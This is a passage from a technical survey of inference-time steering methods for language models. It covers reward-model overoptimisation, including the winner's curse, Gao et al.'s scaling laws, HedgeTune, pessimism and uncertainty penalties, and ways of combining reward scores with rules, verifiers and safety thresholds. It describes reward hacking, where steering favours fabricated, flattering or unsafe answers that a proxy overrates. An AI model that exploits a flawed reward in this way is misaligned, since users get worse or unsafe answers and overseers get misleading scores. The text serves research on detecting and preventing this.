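The main drawback is speed. The walk needs on the order of $H^2$ steps, and it then has only about a one in $H$ chance of being at a complete answer, so the total is of order $H^3$. Making the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces this to $H^2$, which may be the limit for algorithms of this type. For a 200-token answer, $H^2$ is 40,000 steps, compared with 200 for ordinary generation, before constant factors. If scores can be wrong by a factor of two, the bound on the number of steps grows another sixteenfold. The steps must also run in sequence, whereas SMC can extend all its particles at once and finish in $H$ rounds. Walking over blocks instead of tokens reduces $H$.

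The walk is better suited to high precision, though. Zhu and Lu show that halving the permitted error doubles the bound on SMC's computation but adds only a fixed number of steps to a chain. They get the same scaling from a simpler chain that never deletes tokens. At each step, it generates a whole answer with token-by-token reweighting, records how much the scores distorted the draw, and uses a Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept the new answer or keep the previous one.

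In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete answer, which is faster but can bias the output. One test used a small model trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets, in which square brackets were four times as common. Given an opening of only round brackets, the model often failed to close them properly. The researchers compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and blockwise rejection sampling, each with 25 combinations of block length and number of candidates. No combination beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In an artificial task where trained scorers naturally gave delayed feedback, VGB also reached a valid answer sooner than token-by-token reweighting, and its lead grew with length.

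Another experiment compared the walk with masking, using no learned scorer. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters had to write a 32-token English sentence without the letter "e". The score of a legal prefix was $\alpha^{H-t}$, where $\alpha$ is a rough guess at the probability that the next token will be legal. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the walk deletes on 45% of its moves where the base model gives 96% of its probability to legal tokens. If the base model gives them only 20%, because the natural next word contains an "e", the walk deletes on 80% of its moves and tries different wording. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting sentences more coherent than those from masking across a wide range of $\alpha$.

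These tests all used small models and a final reward of either 0 or 1. The theory covers graded rewards too, but the experiments don't show how well VGB works with a reward model trained on human preferences.

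## Preventing overoptimisation of the reward model

Improving the search can make answers worse, because even an exact sampler reproduces the reward model's mistakes. Using more drafts, more particles or a smaller β makes the sampler more likely to return answers that the reward model overrates.

### The winner's curse

Economists call the underlying effect the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in best-of-n, where the winning draft probably scored highest partly because it was good and partly because the reward model overrated it.

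The score of the highest-scoring draft tends to overstate its quality, but this alone does not make answers worse. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A draft that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than the average draft. Stronger selection widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

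In the four-answer example, suppose the scores of A, B and C are correct, but D, which scores 4, is a fluent but fabricated answer with a true reward of 0.

| Setting | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 1.57 | 0.74 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 2.71 | 0.59 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 3.84 | 0.12 |
| Best of 6 | 2.25 | 1.19 |
| Best of 16 | 3.09 | 0.85 |
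| Best of 64 | 3.92 | 0.08 |

Mild steering helps because it moves probability from A to B and C. Strong steering moves nearly all the probability to D, while the average score keeps rising.

Best-of-n reaches a higher peak than tilting here because it uses only the order of the scores. D is rare, so it appears in only 26% of batches of six drafts. Tilting also uses the size of the scores, and at β = 1, D's 2-point lead over C multiplies the odds of D relative to C by 7.4. Clipping scores at 3 would raise the true reward at β = 1 from 0.59 to 0.88.

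### The first measurement

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true rewards. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they steered with the small models and graded the results with the large one.

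The true reward rose and then fell as the output moved away from the base model. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain from best-of-n closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each small reward model. The formula peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 drafts, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

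Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger base model gained less from steering, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so using a larger base model did not make a weak reward model safer to optimise.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and selection then favours answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

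The experiment replaces people with a large reward model, which leaves out a source of error that real systems still have. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same mistake.

### How many times can the true reward turn?

Khalaf and colleagues try to explain the shape of the curve. They replace each score with its rank $u$, which runs from 0 to 1, and write the true reward as a function $r(u)$. They prove that as steering gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

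The theorem requires stronger steering to shift probability consistently towards higher ranks. More precisely, for any two strengths, the ratio of the density at the higher strength to the density at the lower one must increase with $u$. The rate at which the log-density changes with strength must also increase with $u$. Best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and tilting by rank satisfy both conditions.

Khalaf and colleagues state the result for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. A counterexample is

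$$r(u) = 0.3u - 0.5u^2 + 0.25u^3$$

Under best-of-n, the average of this reward rises until $n$ is 2 or 3, falls slightly until about 12, and then rises again. For best-of-n and tilting by rank, the single turning point is guaranteed if $r(u)$ itself turns at most once. That leaves four patterns:

| True reward, from the lowest-ranked answers to the highest | Effect of steering harder |
|---|---|
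| Rises throughout | Keeps improving the output |
| Rises, then falls | Improves it up to a point, then makes it worse |
| Falls, then rises | Makes it worse at first, then improves it |
| Falls throughout | Makes it worse from the start |

The four-answer example follows the second pattern, reward hacking. In the third, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking", an engineer who stops at the first decline would miss the later gain.

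### Finding the turning point with true rewards

HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses the steering strength in three steps:

1. Collect answers from the base model, and record both the reward model's score and a true reward for each.
2. Convert the scores to ranks.
3. Calculate how the average true reward would change with the steering strength, and find the setting at which the change is zero.

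For best-of-n, the last step solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

For soft best-of-n, steering should stop when the rank and the true reward have zero covariance among the steered answers, that is, when a higher score no longer goes with a better answer. With raw scores instead of ranks, the covariance in the four-answer example is 0.42 before steering, 0.04 at β = 2 and −0.57 at β = 1, so the best β is just under 2.

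In the main experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The reward models had 44 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the true rewards. Where the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found settings near the peak. Some of the small reward models disagreed with the true reward throughout, and for those it was best not to steer at all.

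In a more artificial test, the score was correct except for the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With around 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

HedgeTune needs true rewards only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. If that model also scores fluent fabrications highly, however, HedgeTune will tune the system to produce them.

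A better setting also can't correct the reward model's ordering. In the four-answer example, HedgeTune would choose six drafts, giving an average true reward of 1.19, although always answering C would give 2. The same setting must also be used for many prompts, which may have different turning points. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar limit in systems that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, soft selection reduced the harm only modestly, and no single strength was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

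### Inference-time pessimism

In best-of-n, the number of drafts controls both how widely the sampler searches and how strongly it favours high scores. Huang and colleagues show why this is a problem. If rewards run from 0 to $R$, the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers is $\varepsilon$, and $C$ measures coverage of good answers, then best-of-n falls short of a good comparison distribution by at most about

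$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

up to constant factors. The first term shrinks as the sampler finds more good answers. The second grows as it finds more overrated ones. With an error of 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at 100 drafts and 1 at 10,000, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

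Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the two roles. It samples from

$$\pi(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution gives the best trade-off when the penalty for leaving the base model is the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is

$$\chi^2(q \,\|\, p) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

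It penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL does, so the factor multiplying that probability grows in proportion to the answer's score instead of exponentially.

At β = 1 in the four-answer example, $\lambda$ is −0.2 and the multipliers for A to D are 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 4.2. The probabilities become 0.10, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.21, with an average score of 1.86 and an average true reward of 1.02. An exponentially tilted distribution with the same average score has an average true reward of only about 0.73. But β still matters, because at β = 0.1 pessimism puts all the probability on D.

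The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ answers and score them.
2. Choose $\lambda$ so that the average multiplier over those answers is 1.
3. Draw more answers and accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible one. Return the first accepted answer, or one further draft if none of $n$ is accepted.

The number of drafts needed is roughly $R/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 10 drafts, whereas rejection sampling can need 22,000 for the exponential target. With $\beta$ fixed, extra drafts bring the sampler closer to its target without making the target favour high-scoring drafts more strongly, so the guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. If a small number of drafts happened to beat the guarantee, adding more can still lower the true reward, but not below the guaranteed level.

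Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a budget of 8,192 drafts. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model, with best-of-n first and pessimism second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU maths and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
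| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Pessimism clearly prevented the loss on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism because it used the best β for each case, while best-of-n used a fixed, very large number of drafts. Huang and colleagues suspect that grading tasks only as right or wrong hides some of pessimism's advantage.

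The ideal β depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which an engineer usually doesn't know. Pessimism also doesn't help much when the overrated answers are common, because favouring a common answer requires only a small move away from the base model.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A χ² penalty treats all rare answers alike, including excellent ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this too conservative and instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Their method, caution, adapts a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards a system for exploring situations it can't yet predict:

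1. Take the reward model's internal state at one of its layers, and leave the reward model unchanged.
2. Train a small network to predict that state on ordinary answers from the base model.
3. For each new draft, measure the squared prediction error and subtract a multiple of it from the score.
4. Return the draft with the highest adjusted score.

The small network predicts well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score is less reliable. Training it requires prompts and sampled answers but no human judgements. Scoring a draft takes about as much extra computation as running the reward model again.

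Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama 3.2 3B and up to 512 drafts per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. Each cell shows the best percentage accuracy at any number of drafts, then the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
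| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model was so misleading that best-of-512 was right less than 2% of the time.

The predictor has to match the reward model's internal state well, but not too well. A larger network matched it more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because its predictions were also good for unusual answers. Predicting a random network's output instead of the reward model's state worked much worse.

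In one example, a word problem about laundry, the reward model gave the highest score out of 1,000 drafts to a long, step-by-step answer that was wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th place. That draft also ignored the required answer format, so some of caution's improvement may come from favouring the usual format rather than better reasoning.

Caution can't detect a mistake in a familiar-looking answer. If D is an ordinary-looking paragraph with a false date, the prediction error may be small and D keeps its high score. Caution can also reject a good answer for being original, which would be a serious drawback for creative writing.

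### Pooling several scorers

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one may not exploit the others. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the base model with any number of other language models and reward models. Their target is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x,y)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is a reward or a model's log-probability and $\omega_i$ is its weight. They call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. To sample from it, they draw answers from the base model and use soft best-of-n with a suitably adjusted score.

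Calibration samples answers to about 200 questions with known solutions, then adjusts the weights step by step to raise the expected true reward. It can make a weight negative, as it did in a multiple-choice test with an artificial reward model that was right less than about 40% of the time. The model's preference for an answer then became useful evidence that the answer was wrong.

In the main test, four small language models scored each other's draft solutions to GSM8K problems. A different model wrote the drafts for each row of the table, and the figures are percentage accuracies averaged over batches of 20 to 200 drafts.

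| Model writing the drafts | One draft | Best uncalibrated best-of-n | Highest SLOP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration added one to three points for the weaker models and nothing for the strongest. When Gemma wrote the drafts, the pool relied mostly on Phi, which had a weight of 33.9 compared with −0.04 for Gemma. The result was 62.8%, well below the 81.5% that Phi reaches by writing a single answer. The scorers were ordinary language models, so the test doesn't show how well the method combines reward models trained on human preferences.

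Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also calculate how much extra scorers can help. Suppose $m$ equally good scorers each have to separate a correct answer from an incorrect one, their margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and every pair has correlation $\eta$. The best combination is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma_0^2\,(1 + \eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

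where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_0 = 1$, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Four independent scorers reach 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, four reach only 90%, and no number of scorers gets past about 92%.

In the extreme case, every scorer shares the same bias. If all of them give D a 4 and agree on the other answers, no weighting of their scores can put D below C without also reversing the order of A, B and C. Only the base model's probabilities could then lower D's ranking. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may well share biases, because they learn from the same judges' mistakes.

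### How much can preference data support?

More training data should make a reward model safer to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the steered output may have a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the base model, the average gain in true reward is at most

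$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is small, the steering strength limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data limits the gain, and steering harder risks overoptimisation without raising the maximum gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL divergence that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

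The ceiling rises very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then measured the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact square root. Tilting gave similar results.

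A more basic question is whether any finite amount of data would be enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) answer it for pass-or-fail rewards in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. The learner knows a class of possible reward functions that includes the true one. It receives prompts with several base-model answers, each marked pass or fail, and must learn to pick a passing answer from a new batch of answers with high probability. The paper assumes that the base model has at least a fixed chance of passing on almost every prompt.

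They define the alignment dimension of a class of reward functions as the length of the longest list that the class can shatter. Each item in the list has a prompt and two answers. The class shatters the list if, for every way of choosing one winner from each pair of answers, some reward function in the class passes all the winners and fails all the losers. The class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite.

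Suppose an answer passes if it has at most some unknown number of words. No function in this class passes the longer of two answers and fails the shorter, so the dimension is 0. The learner needs no data, because it can always pick the shortest draft. If the rule could be either a maximum or a minimum length, the dimension is 1, and the learner has to find out whether short or long answers pass. If the class contains every possible reward function, the dimension is infinite, because labels on some prompts give no information about other prompts.

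The theorem separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones, but it gives no guarantee about any actual reward model, because it assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. Nobody knows whether a neural network of a given size can represent what people mean by helpfulness. Hanneke and colleagues also leave graded rewards for later work.

### Steering and training against the same reward

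Training a model's weights against a reward model can also overoptimise the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimise the proxy. A KL divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning can therefore be excessive for best-of-n. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the true rewards were much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a somewhat higher one.

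"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, at any given KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without a KL penalty during training. The penalty therefore acted like stopping the training early. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings.

Best-of-n samples drafts from the unchanged base model, so in the four-answer example each draft still has only a 5% chance of being D, the overrated answer. Training can make D the model's usual answer, and can reinforce behaviours that the original model hardly ever showed.

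Steering is also easier to undo than training. An engineer who finds a problem can lower $n$, raise β or replace the reward model, and the next request will use the new setting. Fixing a trained model means restoring an earlier copy of its weights or training it further. *IR³* (2026), for example, proposes four ways to repair a model that has learned to exploit its reward, and all involve further fine-tuning.

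Weaker steering only partly prevents overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and that even an improved reward can fail if the system optimises it too aggressively. Adding a separate safety model doesn't remove the problem either. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) explains that a learned safety filter accepts some unsafe answers, and that choosing the accepted answer with the highest reward can then make unsafe answers more common in the output.

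### Warning signs

Length is one of the easiest signs of overoptimisation to check. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. If answers get longer as $n$ grows, an engineer can compare answers of similar length to see whether the higher-scoring ones are still better.

Formatting can also mislead a reward model. Yu and colleagues describe reward models that favour elaborate, step-by-step presentation whether or not the answer is correct. If headings, lists and confident summaries become more common under stronger steering, they may reflect this bias rather than better answers.

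Flattery is harder to count. A reward model trained on people's choices may have learned to favour agreement because people like it. One test is to ask the same factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and see whether stronger steering makes the answers agree with the user more often.

The most general sign of overoptimisation is a gap between the score used for steering and a held-out score, which comes from a judge that played no part in the steering. The winner's curse creates a gap even while answers are improving, so a gap alone doesn't show that steering has gone too far. In the four-answer example, the best setting for best-of-n already has an average score of 2.25 but a true reward of only 1.19. A held-out score that levels off or falls while the steering score keeps rising is a clearer warning.

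## Combining reward scores with hard rules and with each other

When a program can recognise an answer that the reward model overrates, a system can forbid that answer instead of relying on gentle steering to keep it rare. Suppose the fabricated answer D in the four-answer example cites a nonexistent court case, and a database lookup detects this. The system can then exclude D and use the reward model to choose among A, B and C.

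### Multiplying a rule by a score

Rules and scores are both potentials, so the system multiplies them:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\;\mathbf{1}[y \text{ obeys the rule}]\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At β = 1, the products for A, B and C are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.11, as before, and D's is 0. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.34, 0.46 and 0. The odds among A, B and C haven't changed, and D's probability stays at zero whatever the value of β.

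By contrast, a large penalty still leaves D possible. Subtracting 5 points from its reward gives it a probability of 0.8% at β = 1 and 2.1% at β = 2. The penalty weakens as β grows because β divides it along with the rest of the score.

Loula and colleagues ran fast checks on every token and slow ones at intervals. Reward models are slow, so a combined sampler can work in this order:

1. Before each token, mask the tokens that a cheap rule forbids, and record how much probability the mask leaves.
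2. At the end of each sentence or line, run the slower checks and drop the particles that fail. Score the survivors with the reward model and update their weights.
3. When the answers are complete, check every rule exactly, and use the final reward to choose among those that pass.

The record in step 1 corrects for the mask's distortion. If a mask leaves only 20% of the base model's probability, the particle's weight falls by a factor of five. At β = 1, the predicted reward would have to rise by 1.6 points to offset that.

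The order of checking and picking within step 3 matters too. With 16 drafts, the highest-scoring one is D 56% of the time, so a system that picks the winner before checking it has nothing to return in those cases. A system that checks first fails only when all 16 drafts are D.

For unfinished text, a system can't just multiply a forecast for the rule by a forecast for the reward. The opening that leads to B, C or D has a 90% chance of obeying the rule and an average potential of 9.3, and the product is 8.4. But more than half of the average potential comes from D, which the rule excludes, so the true combined value is only 3.8. A token-by-token sampler that used the product would choose this opening 89% of the time instead of 79%.

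### Rules that lead to unfamiliar text

A reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, and a strict rule can confine the sampler to answers that hardly ever appear among them. If one base-model answer in a thousand satisfies the rule, conditioning on it produces a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, before the reward has any influence. Best-of-n would need about 2,700 drafts to reach the same divergence. Unlike best-of-n, the rule doesn't favor answers that the reward model overrates, but the reward model's average accuracy is now a poor guide to its accuracy on the text it has to score. An average error of 0.01 across all the base model's answers could be an average error of 10 across the one in a thousand that satisfy the rule.

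Some of that error is harmless. If a rule bans the letter "e" and the reward model lowers the score of every allowed answer by the same amount, the error cancels when the sampler rescales the probabilities. Errors that differ among the allowed answers cause problems. For example, a JSON format might require a phone number field when the base model can't supply the correct number. The reward model might score an invented number above an empty field because the record looks more complete, and the format check would accept either.

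One test is to have people pick the better answer from pairs in which both answers obey the rule, and measure how often the reward model gives that answer the higher score. If the rate is close to 50%, the rule alone is probably better than the rule plus the score.

### Ranking with a score and accepting with a verifier

Some exact checks, such as a program's full test suite, take too long to run on every draft. Reward scores can then determine which drafts to check first. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study how to find one passing draft at the lowest total cost, when each draft costs $c_{\text{gen}}$ to write and score and each check costs $c_{\text{ver}}$.

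If the system knew $h(R)$, the probability that a draft with score $R$ passes, the best policy would check a draft only when that probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, where

$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{h(R) - \tau,\, 0\}\big] = \tau\, c_{\text{gen}}$$

The expected cost is then $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$. Suppose a draft costs 1 and a check costs 10. One draft in ten scores high, and these drafts pass half the time, while the rest pass 1% of the time. The threshold is 0.25, so the system checks only the high-scoring drafts, at an average cost of 40. Checking every draft would raise the average to 186.

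In practice $h$ is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt. The algorithm that Dughmi and colleagues propose, ADAP, therefore works in rounds with growing budgets:

1. Write a batch of new drafts, score them, and add them to a pool of unchecked drafts.
2. Check the highest-scoring drafts in the pool, up to this round's limit, and return the first that passes.
3. Remove the drafts that failed, roughly double the budget, and repeat.

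If a draft takes 1 unit of compute and a check takes 10, the first round has 8 drafts and up to 6 checks. The second adds 32 drafts and up to 12 checks, and the third adds 64 drafts and up to 24 checks. Easy prompts finish early, and a good draft that wasn't selected in one round stays in the pool for the next.

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP at these prices on competition maths and programming problems, using small Qwen2.5 models to write the drafts. The table shows the average cost per problem and the share of runs that found a passing answer.

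| Policy | Maths cost | Maths success | Coding cost | Coding success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan for each run, in hindsight | 602 | 100% | 180 | 100% |
| ADAP | 1,819 | 100% | 748 | 100% |
| One fixed plan at ADAP's budget | 1,816 | 74.4% | 746 | 88.0% |
| One fixed plan that always succeeds | 4,597 | 100% | 3,788 | 100% |
| Five plans matched to known difficulty | 1,584 | 100% | 799 | 100% |

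ADAP did about as well as a system given each problem's difficulty class (one of five) in advance. The test excluded problems that the model never solved in its stored samples, including 33 of the 60 maths problems. ADAP would never stop on a problem the model can't solve, so a real system needs a compute limit. The maths verifier also compared answers with the published solution, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Checking code by running tests is more realistic.

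Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge of the scores and pass rates. The proof assumes that a higher-scoring draft is at least as likely to pass as a lower-scoring one. This can fail with an overoptimised reward model, whose highest-scoring drafts may be among the worst. ADAP would then waste checks on them but would still return only answers that pass.

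### Sums, minimums and thresholds

For many qualities no exact check exists, and a system has several learned scores to reconcile. Suppose four replies to a question about mixing two medicines have these scores out of ten:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: full instructions, no warning | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Q: full answer with a short warning | 8 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
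| R: general advice with a long warning | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| S: refusal | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

The sum selects P, because its helpfulness makes up for its safety failure. The minimum selects R. A safety threshold of 5 excludes P and then selects Q, the most helpful of the rest.

Giving safety more weight doesn't fix the problem with the sum. P scores highest when the weight is below 1.5, and the refusal scores highest when it is above 1.5. No weight selects Q or R, although both are reasonable replies. Even if a weight works on one prompt, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the safety score on another.

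Under the minimum and the threshold, unlike the sum, the choice of reply can depend on the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores. Adding 3 to every safety score for one prompt doesn't change which reply has the highest sum, but it would let P pass the threshold. A threshold therefore needs scores with a stable meaning, such as calibrated probabilities.

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) present SITAlign, a decoding method that maximises one score subject to a minimum for each of the others. It is based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue a main goal and accept anything good enough on the rest. To justify using minimums, the researchers compared a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0 with GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 rated more than 90% of replies scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so there is little to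 gain from raising the score further, although up to one in ten of those replies were not rated harmless.

At each token, SITAlign samples ten candidates and estimates the final scores each would lead to. It then calculates the weight needed for each threshold and draws the next token from the distribution tilted by the weighted scores. A threshold that the text already meets comfortably gets a weight of zero.

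On a safety dataset, with GPT-4 as judge, SITAlign's replies won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than those of a weighted-sum method. Both methods met the harmlessness threshold, which was only a 50% rate of wins or ties against the baseline model. The weighted-sum method scored higher on harmlessness, so SITAlign traded some harmlessness for helpfulness. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the threshold is set at the right level.

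SITAlign also applies its thresholds to averages over the possible next tokens, which is weaker than applying them to each token. If a system choosing among the four medical replies only has to reach an average safety of 5, it gets the highest average helpfulness by giving P, the dangerous reply, five times in six and the refusal otherwise. This meets the threshold with an average helpfulness of 8.5, compared with 8 for always giving Q.

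### Setting a price on harm

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, uses an average limit to choose the weight in a sum. The method, LARA, has one model for reward and another for cost, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. It looks for the distribution with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, subject to an average cost of at most $\tau$ across all prompts. The solution is a tilted distribution with the score

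$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price: the number of reward points that one point of cost takes away. Raising it never raises the average cost, because

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(c \mid x)\big] \le 0$$

so a binary search on a set of sample answers can find the right price. If D has a cost of 1 and the other answers cost nothing, then at β = 1 a price of 2.3 brings D's probability down from 53% to 10%, and a price of 4.7 brings it down to 1%. No finite price removes it.

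Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the price on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. For Llama 3.2 3B and best-of-20, different limits gave these results:

| Limit on average cost | Price λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | out of reach |

The weight on safety rises steeply near the end because best-of-20 is already picking nearly the safest of its 20 answers, so increasing the weight can't make the output much safer.

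With a limit of −4 and separate reward and cost models as judges, LARA with best-of-n balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that don't change the model's weights. Safe RLHF, which trains the weights under the same kind of constraint, did better. The calibrated penalty is only a heuristic in token-by-token methods, all of which made Llama less helpful than it was without steering.

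GPT-4o-mini's ratings for best-of-n barely changed between a weight of 0, the calibrated weight of 0.6 and a weight of 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT blends helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the judging models. That is plausible, but the judging models may also share preferences with the steering models that a reader wouldn't notice, and only human ratings could settle the question.

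A limit on average harm also doesn't control how the harm is spread across prompts. A 10% rate of harmful answers could mean a 10% risk on every prompt or certain harm on one prompt in ten. *Safety Game* (2025) instead sets a limit for each prompt, solves a small linear program over a fixed set of drafts, and keeps a safe default reply as a fallback.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for exceeding a cost limit. It reports that more than 90% of responses were safe with ten drafts, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF, although its base model had also received safety training.

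### Intervening only when predicted safety falls

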